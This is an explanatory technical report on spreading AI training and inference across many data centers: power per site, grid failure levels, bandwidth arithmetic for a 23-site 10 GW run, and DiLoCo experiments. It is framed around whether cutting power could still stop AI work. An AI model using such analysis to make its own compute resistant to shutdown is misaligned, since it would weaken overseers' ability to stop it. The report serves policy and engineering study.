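# How far AI training and inference can be spread across many sites, and what a power cut would still reach

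## What training and running a model require, and what a power cut reaches

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on specialized chips in data centers, often tens of thousands to a building. Training uses these chips to adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model performs well. Inference uses them to run the finished model and answer requests. Both stop when the chips lose electricity, and a single site can now hold a great many chips. According to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a list from the AI hardware research organization Epoch AI, the computers at one Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW) in November 2026. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

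Companies already have a reason to spread this work over several sites, because a single site may not be able to get enough power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates past growth to a leading system of 2 million chips that needs 9 gigawatts (GW) in June 2030. The largest US power plant can generate around 7 GW, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). Whether spreading the work also makes it harder to switch off depends on how much each part relies on the others.

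### One training step

A training run repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The chips first take in a batch of text. For recent language models, a batch is typically 4 to 60 million tokens (word fragments), according to *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open-source book on training. In the forward pass, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. In the backward pass, the chips measure how far off the predictions were and compute the gradient, a list of small corrections, one for each parameter. An update rule called the optimizer then uses the gradient to change the parameters, and the next batch starts from the updated model.

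Ostrovsky puts a recent frontier training run at around 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 2 × 10^15 of them per second, so a single H100 would need some 1,600 years. Thousands of chips therefore share each batch, and they exchange and average their gradients before any chip updates its copy of the model. Each chip computes its gradient from different text, so the copies would drift apart if each chip applied only its own corrections. Averaging also makes every chip wait for the slowest. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating each other several times a second.

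The exchange is also large. A gradient has one entry per parameter, so for a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per entry, it comes to 140 gigabytes (GB) per step. How long the exchange takes depends on the link's bandwidth, the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency, the delay before data arrives at the other end. Both get worse with distance. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that long-distance links are 10 to 100 times slower than the links between chips inside a cluster, with a latency of up to 200 milliseconds between the United States and Australia.

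Memory is the other constraint. During training, the chips usually store 16 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the working value, 2 for the gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the value and 8 for the optimizer's running averages. One copy of a fairly modest model, with 70 billion parameters, therefore takes up 1,120 GB. That fills 14 H100s, which hold 80 GB each, before counting the intermediate results of the calculation. Narayanan uses 18 bytes per parameter for Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, which makes 6,120 GB, or 77 chips.

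Engineers divide the work in three ways, and large runs usually combine them:

- Data parallelism gives different data to each replica (a full copy of the model, on one machine or a group of machines), and the replicas then combine their corrections.
- Pipeline parallelism places different layers of one model on different machines, which pass intermediate results along.
- Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a single layer among several chips, which have to merge their partial results layer after layer.

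Tensor parallelism needs so much communication that engineers normally keep it inside one machine and use data and pipeline parallelism between machines. In the course notes *CS336 Lecture 7*, tuananhbui89 derives this rule of thumb from the speed of the links. A run spread over several sites is therefore most naturally divided between whole replicas or between groups of layers.

### Running a finished model

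Inference needs only the forward pass. There are no gradients to average and no optimizer state to store, so the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB instead of 1,120 GB. Quantization, which stores each number in fewer bits, reduces this further. A model too big for one chip still has to run on several, and those chips exchange intermediate results for every token they produce. But replicas serving different users don't need to exchange data with each other, because their parameters aren't changing.

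Distance from the user hardly matters either. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* compares the roughly 12.5 milliseconds a signal takes to travel from Texas to New York with the roughly 10 seconds a model needs to write a 1,000-word answer at 100 words per second. A company that loses one site can in principle send its requests to a distant one, and users would notice only if the remaining chips were already busy.

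### How many chips a megawatt feeds

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, but a site has to supply much more than that per chip. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rating by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for network switches and other computing equipment, and by 1.4 for cooling and electrical losses. Together these multiply the rating by 2.44, to about 1.7 kilowatts (kW) for an H100. The factors come largely from a newer Nvidia system, so they fit the H100 only roughly. For efficient operators such as Google and Amazon, Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 1.2 instead of 1.4, which lowers the result to about 1.5 kW.

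The figure is similar at a real site. Colossus 1, the Memphis data center built by xAI (now SpaceXAI), started as a 140 MW facility, according to Ostrovsky. Epoch AI puts its computing power in September 2024 at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, which works out to 1.4 kW per H100.

Newer chips do more computing per watt, so it helps to count in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, should reach about a million of them on 1.2 GW, or 1.2 kW each. The table applies both figures to three sizes of site. Its last column shows how long the H100s would take to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP at their theoretical peak. Real runs achieve well under half of that speed, so they would take at least twice as long.

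| Site power | H100 chips (1.4 kW each) | H100-equivalents in newer chips (1.2 kW each) | 10^26 FLOP on the H100s, at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | about 700 | about 830 | 2.2 years |
| 25 MW | about 18,000 | about 21,000 | 33 days |
| 1 GW | about 710,000 | about 830,000 | 20 hours |

Small sites are limited much more by speed than by memory. The 700 chips at a 1 MW site have 56,000 GB of memory in total, and the training state of a trillion-parameter model takes about 16,000 GB. The site could therefore hold a complete replica of the model, but it couldn't train the model alone in any useful time.

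### Where the power can fail

Electricity reaches a chip through a chain of equipment, and the further up the chain a failure occurs, the more chips go dark.

The lowest level is the single building. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) explains that a transformer usually reduces the incoming supply to 11,000–15,000 volts, cables carry it around the building, and further transformers reduce it to about 400 volts for the racks. Epoch AI estimates 147 MW for each building at Abilene, so losing one means losing roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents. A cooling failure can have the same effect, because the chips have to shut down before they overheat.

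A substation connects the building to the high-voltage network. A big campus may have its own substation, while smaller data centers share one. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reviews a disturbance in July 2024 that knocked out about 60 data center loads of 2 to 85 MW each, served by 25 to 30 substations.

The next level is the region in which one utility or grid operator, called a balancing authority, matches electricity supply to demand from moment to moment. If supply and demand fall out of balance, local or even wide-area blackouts can follow. The U.S. Energy Information Administration, in *U.S. electric system is made up of interconnections and balancing authorities* (2016), counted 36 balancing authorities in the eastern grid, 37 in the western grid, and one for most of Texas.

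The top level is the synchronous grid, a region whose generators all run in step, so one disturbance can affect all of it. The Department of Energy's *Learn More About Interconnections* lists two major and three minor synchronous grids in North America. The Eastern Interconnection reaches from the Atlantic to the foot of the Rockies, and the Western Interconnection covers the area west of that, from western Canada to Baja California. The minor ones are Texas, Quebec and Alaska. Links exist between the Eastern, Western and Texas grids, but little if any electricity crosses them, according to *The Bulk Power System* by WECC, which oversees reliability in the West. A collapse of one grid would normally leave the others running.

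These levels are less separate than they look. On July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure took one 230-kilovolt line out of service in Northern Virginia, and data centers drawing about 3,800 MW dropped off the grid within moments, the largest such event that PJM, the region's grid operator, has experienced. They dropped off in two waves, the second in response to high voltage caused by the first. Their own protective equipment had reacted to a brief voltage disturbance, although nobody had cut their supply, and PJM thinks they should have stayed connected. Texas RE reports in *Large Load Risk* that the jump in frequency was visible across the whole Eastern Interconnection. Sites with different owners and substations can therefore still drop out together, so counting sites overstates how independent they are.

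Batteries power a data center for the first minutes of an outage. Meier and colleagues give a range from one or two minutes at the largest cloud sites to 15 minutes at sites that serve financial firms. Diesel generators then take over until their fuel runs out. On-site tanks hold enough for up to 48 hours, according to Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022). However, Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly have backup for much less than their full load.

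### What the remaining machines can do

Who controls a dispersed set of machines is a separate question from what happens when some of them stop. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) proposed two terms based on control. Distributed training uses physically distant pools of chips under one coordinating organization, while decentralized training uses machines that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. They concede that no training system had fully eliminated central coordination when they wrote, so ownership is the more practical test. Decentralized runs use machines from many independent owners, usually over the public internet. Dong and colleagues, however, call both kinds decentralized, and in older technical writing "distributed" covers any run on more than one chip.

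Among the concerns Kryś and colleagues raise is ownership, which matters a lot to a government that wants to order a shutdown. It matters less in a power cut, where the effect depends on whether the machines that still have power can carry on without the others. Dispersed work comes in three forms that differ on this point.

**One job that needs every site.** Ordinary synchronized training needs every site because each update uses the gradients from all the chips. Meier and colleagues write that the failure of a single machine stops the entire run, and that stops and restarts can happen tens of times per day. Adding sites to such a job makes it easier to interrupt. If each of 20 sites is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 are up at once only 82% of the time (0.99^20). Checkpoints, which are saved snapshots of the model, limit the damage, so a power failure destroys only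 the work since the last one. For that reason, according to Meier and colleagues, AI training centers typically don't install batteries for their computing equipment. But the run stays stopped until the power returns or the operators rearrange the job to fit the remaining sites.

**A single training job can be built to tolerate losing sites.** Each site holds a complete replica of the model, or several sites hold spare copies of the same layers. The software can leave a missing site out when it averages the sites' updates, and let it catch up later. Replicas that synchronize rarely, as in DiLoCo, suit this design because they work alone for long stretches. With 20 equal sites, losing one slows the job by about a twentieth. Decentralized runs more or less have to work this way because volunteers' machines come and go, whereas a company's distributed run could be built either to tolerate lost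 sites or to need every site. The job may still have a weak point, such as a single server that coordinates all the others.

A model can run as **many independent copies**, where each machine or group of machines runs the whole model and needs nothing from the rest. This works for inference but not for training one shared model, because copies that exchange nothing can't combine what they learn. A power cut stops only the copies it reaches. Commercial chatbots come close to this arrangement, although their copies may depend on shared systems for logins and for routing requests. Kryś and colleagues write that even when anyone can download a model, running it at scale takes specialized chips that typically sit in large clusters.

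Only the second and third forms make the work harder to stop by cutting power at one place, and what counts as one place depends on whether the cut affects a building, a substation or a whole grid. Twenty sites behind the same substation count as one if that substation fails. Losing any one building would barely affect work spread across a thousand home computers in different parts of Texas, but a collapse of the Texas grid would reach nearly all of them.

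## Calculations of the links that distant sites need

Ordinary synchronized training exchanges gradients at every step, so the links between sites limit both how far apart the sites can be and how large a model they can train together. The basic formula is:

synchronization time = signal travel time + data sent ÷ bandwidth

A signal takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer of optical fiber, or 5 milliseconds for 1,000 km, and a company can do little to shorten that delay. It can shorten the time needed to transmit the data, because twice as many fibers carry the same data in half the time. For large models, transmission time usually matters more than signal delay. The 140 GB gradient of a 70-billion-parameter model takes almost two minutes to send over a business internet line of 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), while the signal itself can cross the United States in a few hundredths of a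 second.

### Averaging gradients around a ring

The amount of data depends on how the sites compute the average. If one of 23 sites served as a hub, it would have to receive 22 gradients at every step. Ring all-reduce, a standard alternative, spreads the traffic evenly. Each site cuts its gradient into as many pieces as there are sites and passes one piece at a time to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After nearly one circuit of the ring, each piece has been summed across all the sites. A second circuit delivers the sums to every site.

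With M sites, each site sends 2 × (M − 1)/M gradients per step, which is 1.5 for four sites and 1.9 for 23. The figure always stays below 2, so adding sites adds little load to each link. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show that each participant has to receive at least this much if they pass along running sums. If engineers run the ring in both directions at once, each direction of a link carries about one gradient, and the data travels one circuit instead of two.

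The drawback is that every sum has to pass through every site. If one site loses power, the sums stay incomplete and the other sites wait.

### What limits the length of a step

A slow link would matter little if each step took hours. For a fixed amount of training text, a run can have fewer and longer steps if each step processes a larger batch, but larger batches eventually stop paying off. The gradient from one batch is only an estimate of the best way to change the model. More text makes the estimate more accurate, up to the point where extra accuracy hardly helps. The critical batch size marks roughly where that happens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation by McCandlish and colleagues:

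progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

Doubling the batch doubles the computing per step. This gives 83% more progress per step at a tenth of the critical batch size, where the extra computing is mostly worth it, but only 33% more at the critical size.

The critical batch size grows with the amount of training text. In a formula from Zhang and colleagues, used in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), it rises with the number of training tokens to the power 0.47, so four times as much text roughly doubles it. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports that model size hardly affects it. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that it also rises during a run, so late steps can be longer than early ones.

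A deadline then sets the step time:

longest step = training time × batch size ÷ total training tokens

Companies can't extend the deadline for a training run much. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* says runs rarely last more than six months, because the hardware and software would risk being out of date by the end of a longer run.

### Home internet

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this arithmetic to a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, which takes about 235,000 steps. Every machine would have to send 671 billion 32-bit numbers twice at each step, or about 43 trillion bits in total. A typical home connection uploads 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s), so one synchronization would take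 about 8 days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

This result does not depend on travel time. To finish in 100 days, the run would need a step every 37 seconds, and just sending the data in that time would require about 1.2 terabits per second (Tbit/s), about 20,000 times the home speed. The example also understates the difficulty for home computers because it ignores memory. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, each replica would need about 10,700 GB of memory.

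At 60 Mbit/s, only a model with about 600 million parameters or fewer could synchronize within ten minutes. DiLoCo makes it possible to synchronize once every 500 steps, which would cut the 5,000 years to about ten, so home internet is more of an obstacle to synchronizing at every step than to using home machines at all.

In simulations, ordinary data parallelism needs more bandwidth than a home line provides but less than a large company's dedicated fiber. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), keeping the chips computing 95% of the time took links of about 100 Gbit/s for a model with 1 billion parameters, 200 Gbit/s for 10 billion and 300 Gbit/s for 100 billion. The requirement rises more slowly than model size because a larger model also takes longer to compute each step. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) assumes 0.1 seconds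 per step for the smallest of these models and 4.9 seconds for the largest, and gives a higher figure of 471.5 Gbit/s for the largest. With too little bandwidth, ordinary data parallelism between distant data centers becomes more than 10 to 20 times slower and therefore unusable, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026).

### Ten gigawatts over 23 sites

The calculation is very different for a company that lays its own fiber. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* designs a 10 GW training run split over 23 sites in the eastern United States. One company would run every site, so despite the paper's title, this is distributed rather than decentralized training as Kryś and colleagues define the terms. Each site would be next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The largest plant, Rock Springs in Maryland,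 is idle most of the year and produces about 2% of the electricity it could.

Together the sites would hold about 51,000 racks of 72 Nvidia chips each. Running at 30% of their peak speed, the chips could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. Epoch AI imagines a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, which uses only 4 trillion of them for each token and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

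The link calculation goes as follows:

1. Epoch AI extrapolates the critical batch size from experiments by Bergsma and colleagues and gets 1.1 billion tokens. The run therefore takes about 1.8 million steps, and each may last about 4.8 seconds.
2. It allows synchronization to add at most 5%, or about 250 milliseconds per step. Over the whole run that would be five extra days.
3. A fiber ring through all the sites is 4,800 km long, so the signal takes 24 milliseconds to go around. The switches add about 28 microseconds per site, which is negligible.
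4. The gradient has 72 trillion entries of 16 bits, or about 1.15 petabits. (A petabit is 1,000 terabits.) Over links of 6 petabits per second (Pbit/s), sending it takes about 190 milliseconds.

The total is about 220 milliseconds, which fits within the time available. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable that carries 200 Tbit/s. The network would cost about $410 million ($290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches), compared with about $90 billion for constructing the data centers and another $150 billion for the racks.

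Those links also set a minimum size for each site. In a ring, every site has to pass on the whole gradient, however few chips it has. Each rack in the design has network ports for 28.8 Tbit/s, so a site needs about 420 racks, or roughly 80 MW, to feed two 6 Pbit/s links. The same run couldn't be spread over thousands of small sites without a different way of synchronizing.

The batch size is the least certain number in the calculation, because Epoch AI extrapolates it well beyond published runs. For the same amount of text, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a batch size of 280 to 360 million tokens, depending on which of two published values is used for its constant. The table varies only the batch size and shows how much synchronization would lengthen training if none of it overlapped with computing.

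| Batch size | Time per step | Days added to a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion tokens (Epoch AI's extrapolation) | 4.8 s | 5 |
| 280–360 million tokens (Zhang and colleagues' formula) | 1.2–1.5 s | 14–18 |
| 63 million tokens (DeepSeek-V3's largest batch) | 0.27 s | 81 |

Even the figures in the middle row look tolerable. Sites can start sending the gradients of the last layers while still computing the rest, which reduces the delay, and more bandwidth is cheap compared with the chips. The figures in the bottom row would make the design unattractive, though a run with so much more text could probably use a larger batch than DeepSeek did.

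The imagined run is also much larger than today's. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10^26 FLOP, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic's largest models may have used more, according to a reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. A run of 10^26 FLOP that kept the design's proportions and also took 100 days would need links of only about 50 Tbit/s, less than 1% of the design's bandwidth. But it would draw only about 21 MW, so the company would not need to spread it across sites to get enough power.

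### All 23 sites are on one grid

Epoch AI lists the coordinates of the 23 plants, which are in Illinois, Wisconsin, Ohio, Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland, Virginia, Georgia and South Carolina. The westernmost is near Rockford, Illinois, far east of the Rockies, where the Eastern Interconnection ends, and none is in Texas. All 23 are therefore on the same synchronous grid, and a collapse of that grid could stop all of them. The neighboring gas plants wouldn't necessarily help, because a plant that normally feeds the grid can power a data center alone only if its owner has equipped it to run without the grid.

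There are also fewer separate locations than plants. Two of the Georgia plants are about 300 meters apart, and two of the New Jersey plants are about a kilometer apart. One local fault might take out both plants in a pair.

This design spreads the demand for power across 23 sites, but every site takes part in every step, so losing any one of them stops the run. The site at Dickerson, Maryland, is just across the Potomac from Northern Virginia, where data centers dropped off the grid in July 2026. A similar disturbance in that area could interrupt computing as far away as Wisconsin.

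The design doesn't include the software needed to keep training through the sudden loss of a site, so the run would stop, but the stop needn't last long. Each site holds a complete copy of the model, so the operators could close the ring around the missing site and divide its share of the batch among the others. The largest site supplies about 8% of the power, so the run would continue somewhat more slowly. Epoch AI already divides the batch among the sites in proportion to their computing capacity, and suggests that a site could take a smaller share when its local grid is short of power.

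Sites on different grids could still synchronize quickly enough. In an earlier calculation, Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km loop joining major US data centers, which a signal would take about 55 milliseconds to go around. With the same 6 Pbit/s links, synchronization would take about 247 milliseconds, just within the 250 allowed. The extra fiber would cost roughly $370 million. A company could therefore include sites on the Western and Texas grids, but the collapse of any one of the three grids would then stop the run unless the software could continue without the sites on that grid.

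### Limits from moving data inside a cluster

Epoch AI's design assumes that the chips inside each site already work together efficiently. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph studied that part of the problem in 2024, calculating how large a three-month training run could become before moving data within and between chips took more time than the arithmetic. They found that, with the hardware and methods of the time, efficiency would start to fall at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and a run beyond about 2 × 10^31 FLOP would be impossible, however many chips a company bought.

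The upper limit, called the latency wall, comes from work that has to happen in sequence. Epoch AI assumes a model with 120 layers. Each layer needs four rounds of multiplication per step, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and each round takes at least 9 microseconds because of delays in the chips and the network. A step therefore takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so about 1.8 billion steps fit in three months. With batches of 4 million tokens, the run could process about 7 × 10^15 tokens. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model would have some 400 trillion parameters and take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP to train.

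Both limits depend heavily on the batch size. Doubling it doubles both the number of tokens the run can process and the size of the model that can make good use of them, so the largest possible run becomes four times as big. Using the formula that Zhang and colleagues published a few days before Epoch AI published its account raises the point where efficiency falls from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. An even faster growth rate reported by DeepSeek raises it to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

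The lower limit is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 Epoch AI expected the largest runs to reach it in about three years, but a run of 10^26 FLOP is still 200 times below it. The 10 GW run would exceed it, at 5 × 10^28 FLOP, but that calculation assumes batches of over a billion tokens and newer hardware. These calculations give little reason to think that data movement will force companies to keep training runs small enough for one site or prevent them from using several.

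### Failures, permits and engineering

Real networks are slower than the formula suggests. Nvidia measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between data centers about 1,000 km apart in Illinois and Virginia, roughly double what the speed of light in fiber implies. Its test run still kept over 96% of single-site efficiency. The same delay per kilometer would add about 26 milliseconds to each synchronization in the 10 GW design, but the design could still barely meet its target.

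Equipment failures are a bigger omission. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that chips never fail and always run at constant speed, which they say makes their results optimistic. Epoch AI budgets five extra days for synchronization but none for outages, though it acknowledges that long-distance links add points of failure and make the run less reliable than one on a single campus. Saving checkpoints and scheduling work also become more complicated when 23 sites have to stay synchronized.

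The $410 million may not fully reflect the difficulty of construction. The company would have to get permits for fiber across state lines, follow different rules at each site, and find skilled workers and materials in 23 places. But utilities often prefer several smaller customers to one huge one, and a request to connect more than 200 MW to the grid can take over 55 months. Epoch AI expects companies to get as much power as they can at a single site first, and to prefer distributed clusters once they need more than 10 GW.

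## Experiments with replicas that synchronize rarely

If a run synchronized every 100 steps instead of at every step, the sites would send a hundredth of the data, and the 10 GW design could use much smaller links. But replicas that train alone drift apart, and averaging them may produce a worse model than ordinary training would. Researchers have measured the difference, mostly with DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023.

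### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo uses two optimizers. An inner optimizer, usually the standard AdamW, trains each replica separately, and an outer optimizer combines the results. One round goes as follows:

1. All replicas start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each replica takes H training steps on its own data without contacting the others.
3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from θ. The difference, called the outer gradient, is the net effect of its H steps.
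4. The replicas average their outer gradients.
5. The outer optimizer applies the average to θ, and every replica starts the next round from the result.

For M replicas that end the round with parameters θ₁ to θ_M, the update is:

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + … + (θ − θ_M)] ÷ M

v ← 0.9 × v + Δ

θ ← θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × v)

The last two lines are a common form of Nesterov momentum, with the settings that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) chose in *DiLoCo*. The running sum v carries over from earlier rounds, so the shared model moves further in directions that keep recurring. Without momentum, and with 1 in place of 0.7, the formula would average the replicas' parameters, which performed poorly in the paper's tests.

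Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and the replicas send 8 bits per parameter over links of 1 Gbit/s. Uploading a replica's outer gradient and downloading the average take 80 seconds each, or 160 seconds per exchange. If a step takes 20 seconds and the replicas synchronize every 100 steps (H = 100), each replica computes for 2,000 seconds between exchanges and spends about 7% of its time waiting. Synchronizing at every step would add 160 seconds to each 20-second step, so the run would take nine times as long as it would without communication delays.

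A power cut at one site can stall the whole run even when replicas synchronize rarely. In the original design, the next round can't start until every replica has delivered its outer gradient, so the other sites have to wait. But the run loses at most one round of the missing site's work, which is 33 minutes in this example.

### The first experiments

In their main test, Douillard and colleagues started with a 150-million-parameter model that they had already trained in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. Eight replicas of it then trained for another 64,000 steps each, synchronizing every 500 steps. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

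| Method | Computing and data | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism with an 8× larger batch | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8× as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than data parallelism while communicating 500 times less. A single replica that took eight times as many steps did better still with the same amount of computation, so DiLoCo saved time but used computation less efficiently. Going from 16 replicas to 64 barely changed perplexity, even though the 64 processed four times as much text.

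Some of the other tests more closely resemble site or link failures. In one, each replica's update had a 50% chance of getting lost, in which case that replica carried on from its own parameters. The final perplexity was only 2.1% higher. In another, a run dropped from eight replicas to four halfway through, which is somewhat like losing half the sites for good, although the researchers had planned the change. It ended about as well as a run that went from four to eight, so the total amount of computing mattered much more than its timing.

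*OpenDiLoCo* (2024) independently replicated the main result at the same model size. Eight replicas that synchronized every 500 steps reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 13.68 for data parallelism. Its experiments also included training across three countries. However, these models were tiny, and the largest in the 2023 paper had 400 million parameters.

### Sending the updates in pieces

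DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the peak, because the whole model still crosses the link in one burst while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* made three changes:

- The replicas synchronize a fragment of three layers at a time. For a model with 24 layers, this cuts the peak to an eighth.
- The chips keep training while a fragment is in transit, and merge the result when it arrives. In tests with 500 million parameters, a delay of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. (Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so again lower is better.)
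- The replicas send 4 bits per parameter, which didn't noticeably reduce quality.

With these changes, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 250 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.45, the same as with data parallelism. Training exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418, a 400-fold reduction, because the replicas synchronized a hundredth as often and sent a quarter as many bits per value. Over a 1 Gbit/s link, the run would take an estimated 9 hours instead of 46 days. In the simulations where data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s, Streaming DiLoCo needed 1 to 5 Gbit/s.

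DiLoCo also stores two extra numbers per parameter, the last shared value and the outer momentum, which takes 66% more memory than data parallelism by the same accounting. Streaming DiLoCo uses these numbers for only one fragment of the model at a time, so the rest can stay in the host computer's ordinary memory. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the chips then need only about 2% more memory.

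Most of these experiments used just two replicas, which is a weakness because some ways of overlapping communication with computing get much worse as replicas are added. *LACCO* (2026) tested several on a model with 134 million parameters. In one of them, Eager DiLoCo, each replica applies its own outer gradient immediately instead of waiting for the average. Its loss was 2.946 with two replicas, against 2.941 for ordinary DiLoCo, and 3.445 with 16, against 3.143. A replica's own outer gradient makes up half the average when there are two replicas but only a sixteenth when there are 16, so it becomes a poor substitute. The method that *LACCO* proposes gives all replicas the same update, and its loss stayed within 1% of DiLoCo's throughout.

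### What each extra replica costs

A company with a few large sites could make each site one replica, while a network of home computers might need thousands of replicas. Whether DiLoCo suits both depends on how quickly quality falls as the number of replicas rises.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using a fixed amount of text for each size, and synchronized the replicas every 30 steps. They tuned the batch size and learning rates for each configuration, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the differences. The table shows the change in loss compared with data parallelism.

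| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Adding replicas raises the loss, but by less in larger models. Even a single replica benefits slightly from the outer momentum. With two replicas, DiLoCo first achieved a lower loss than data parallelism at 2.4 billion parameters. Fitted curves predicted that it would stay ahead for larger models, and runs with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters confirmed this.

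Making up a 1% difference in loss takes roughly a quarter more computing. This estimate comes from the data-parallel runs, in which the 2.4-billion-parameter model took about 3.4 times as much computing as the 1.3-billion one and its loss was only 5.4% lower. At that rate, a 2.4-billion-parameter model trained with eight replicas needs about 1.4 times as much computing as one trained with a single replica to reach the same loss.

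Epoch AI puts the figure at 1.5 times, based on the same experiments, and extrapolates to about 6 times for 10,000 replicas. Its result matches a simple rule in which every doubling of the number of replicas raises the cost by the same proportion:

computing needed = 1.5^(number of doublings ÷ 3)

The data stop at eight replicas, which is three doublings from one. Reaching 10,000 replicas takes about 13.3 doublings, so more than ten of them are extrapolated. Epoch AI itself calls the extrapolation naive.

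*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, a newer study by Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), checks part of that range. It used up to 96 replicas of a model with 512 million parameters, again synchronizing every 30 steps and keeping the total amount of text fixed. The study compared several inner optimizers, including AdamW and the newer SPlus. The loss columns below compare each optimizer with ordinary data parallelism with the same optimizer.

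| Replicas | Computing needed under the rule above | Loss with AdamW | Loss with SPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5× | +1.7% | 0% |
| 16 | 1.7× | +3.0% | +0.3% |
| 32 | 2.0× | +5.3% | +0.6% |
| 64 | 2.3× | +8.9% | +1.4% |
| 96 | 2.4× | +12% | +2.1% |

With AdamW, the rule looks much too optimistic. The run with 64 replicas ended at a loss of 2.881, while a 178-million-parameter model trained with ordinary data parallelism reached 2.880 with about an eighth of the computation. Splitting the run among 64 replicas therefore wasted roughly seven-eighths of the computation, compared with the little over half expected from the rule.

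SPlus does far better. With 96 replicas its loss was 2.663, close to the 2.646 that AdamW reached with data parallelism. But a company with a single site could use SOAP, the best optimizer in the comparison for ordinary training, which reached 2.563. Interpolation between the two sizes of model trained with SOAP shows that this gap is equivalent to about a 2.4-fold difference in computing, which happens to match the rule for 96 replicas. Epoch AI's extrapolation thus seems plausible with the best optimizers of 2026, at least up to 96 replicas. A larger model would probably suffer less, since the gap shrank for every optimizer tested as models grew from 178 million to 512 million parameters, but nobody in these studies tested close to 10,000 replicas.

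### Why more replicas hurt

One explanation is that the replicas learn things that conflict. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) compares the problem to merging models trained for different tasks. The more models are merged, and the longer each has trained separately, the more their changes interfere with each other. On this view, synchronizing more often should help.

Belilovsky and colleagues found that drift between replicas can't fully explain the higher loss. They trained a 178-million-parameter model that synchronized after every step, so the replicas had no time to drift. With AdamW and 64 replicas, the loss still rose from 2.880 to 3.157, compared with 3.208 when the replicas synchronized every 30 steps. The two versions used different outer optimizers, so the comparison isn't exact, but most of the increase seems to come from something other than drift.

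Their explanation is that splitting a fixed total batch among 64 replicas gives each one a sixty-fourth of it, which makes its gradients much noisier. AdamW rescales each gradient according to the recent size of its entries. Data parallelism averages the gradients before this step, which cancels much of the noise. In DiLoCo each replica rescales its own noisy gradient first, and averaging the rescaled gradients gives a different result. SPlus reduces the problem by spreading the noise more evenly over all directions, so no single direction gets an especially unreliable update.

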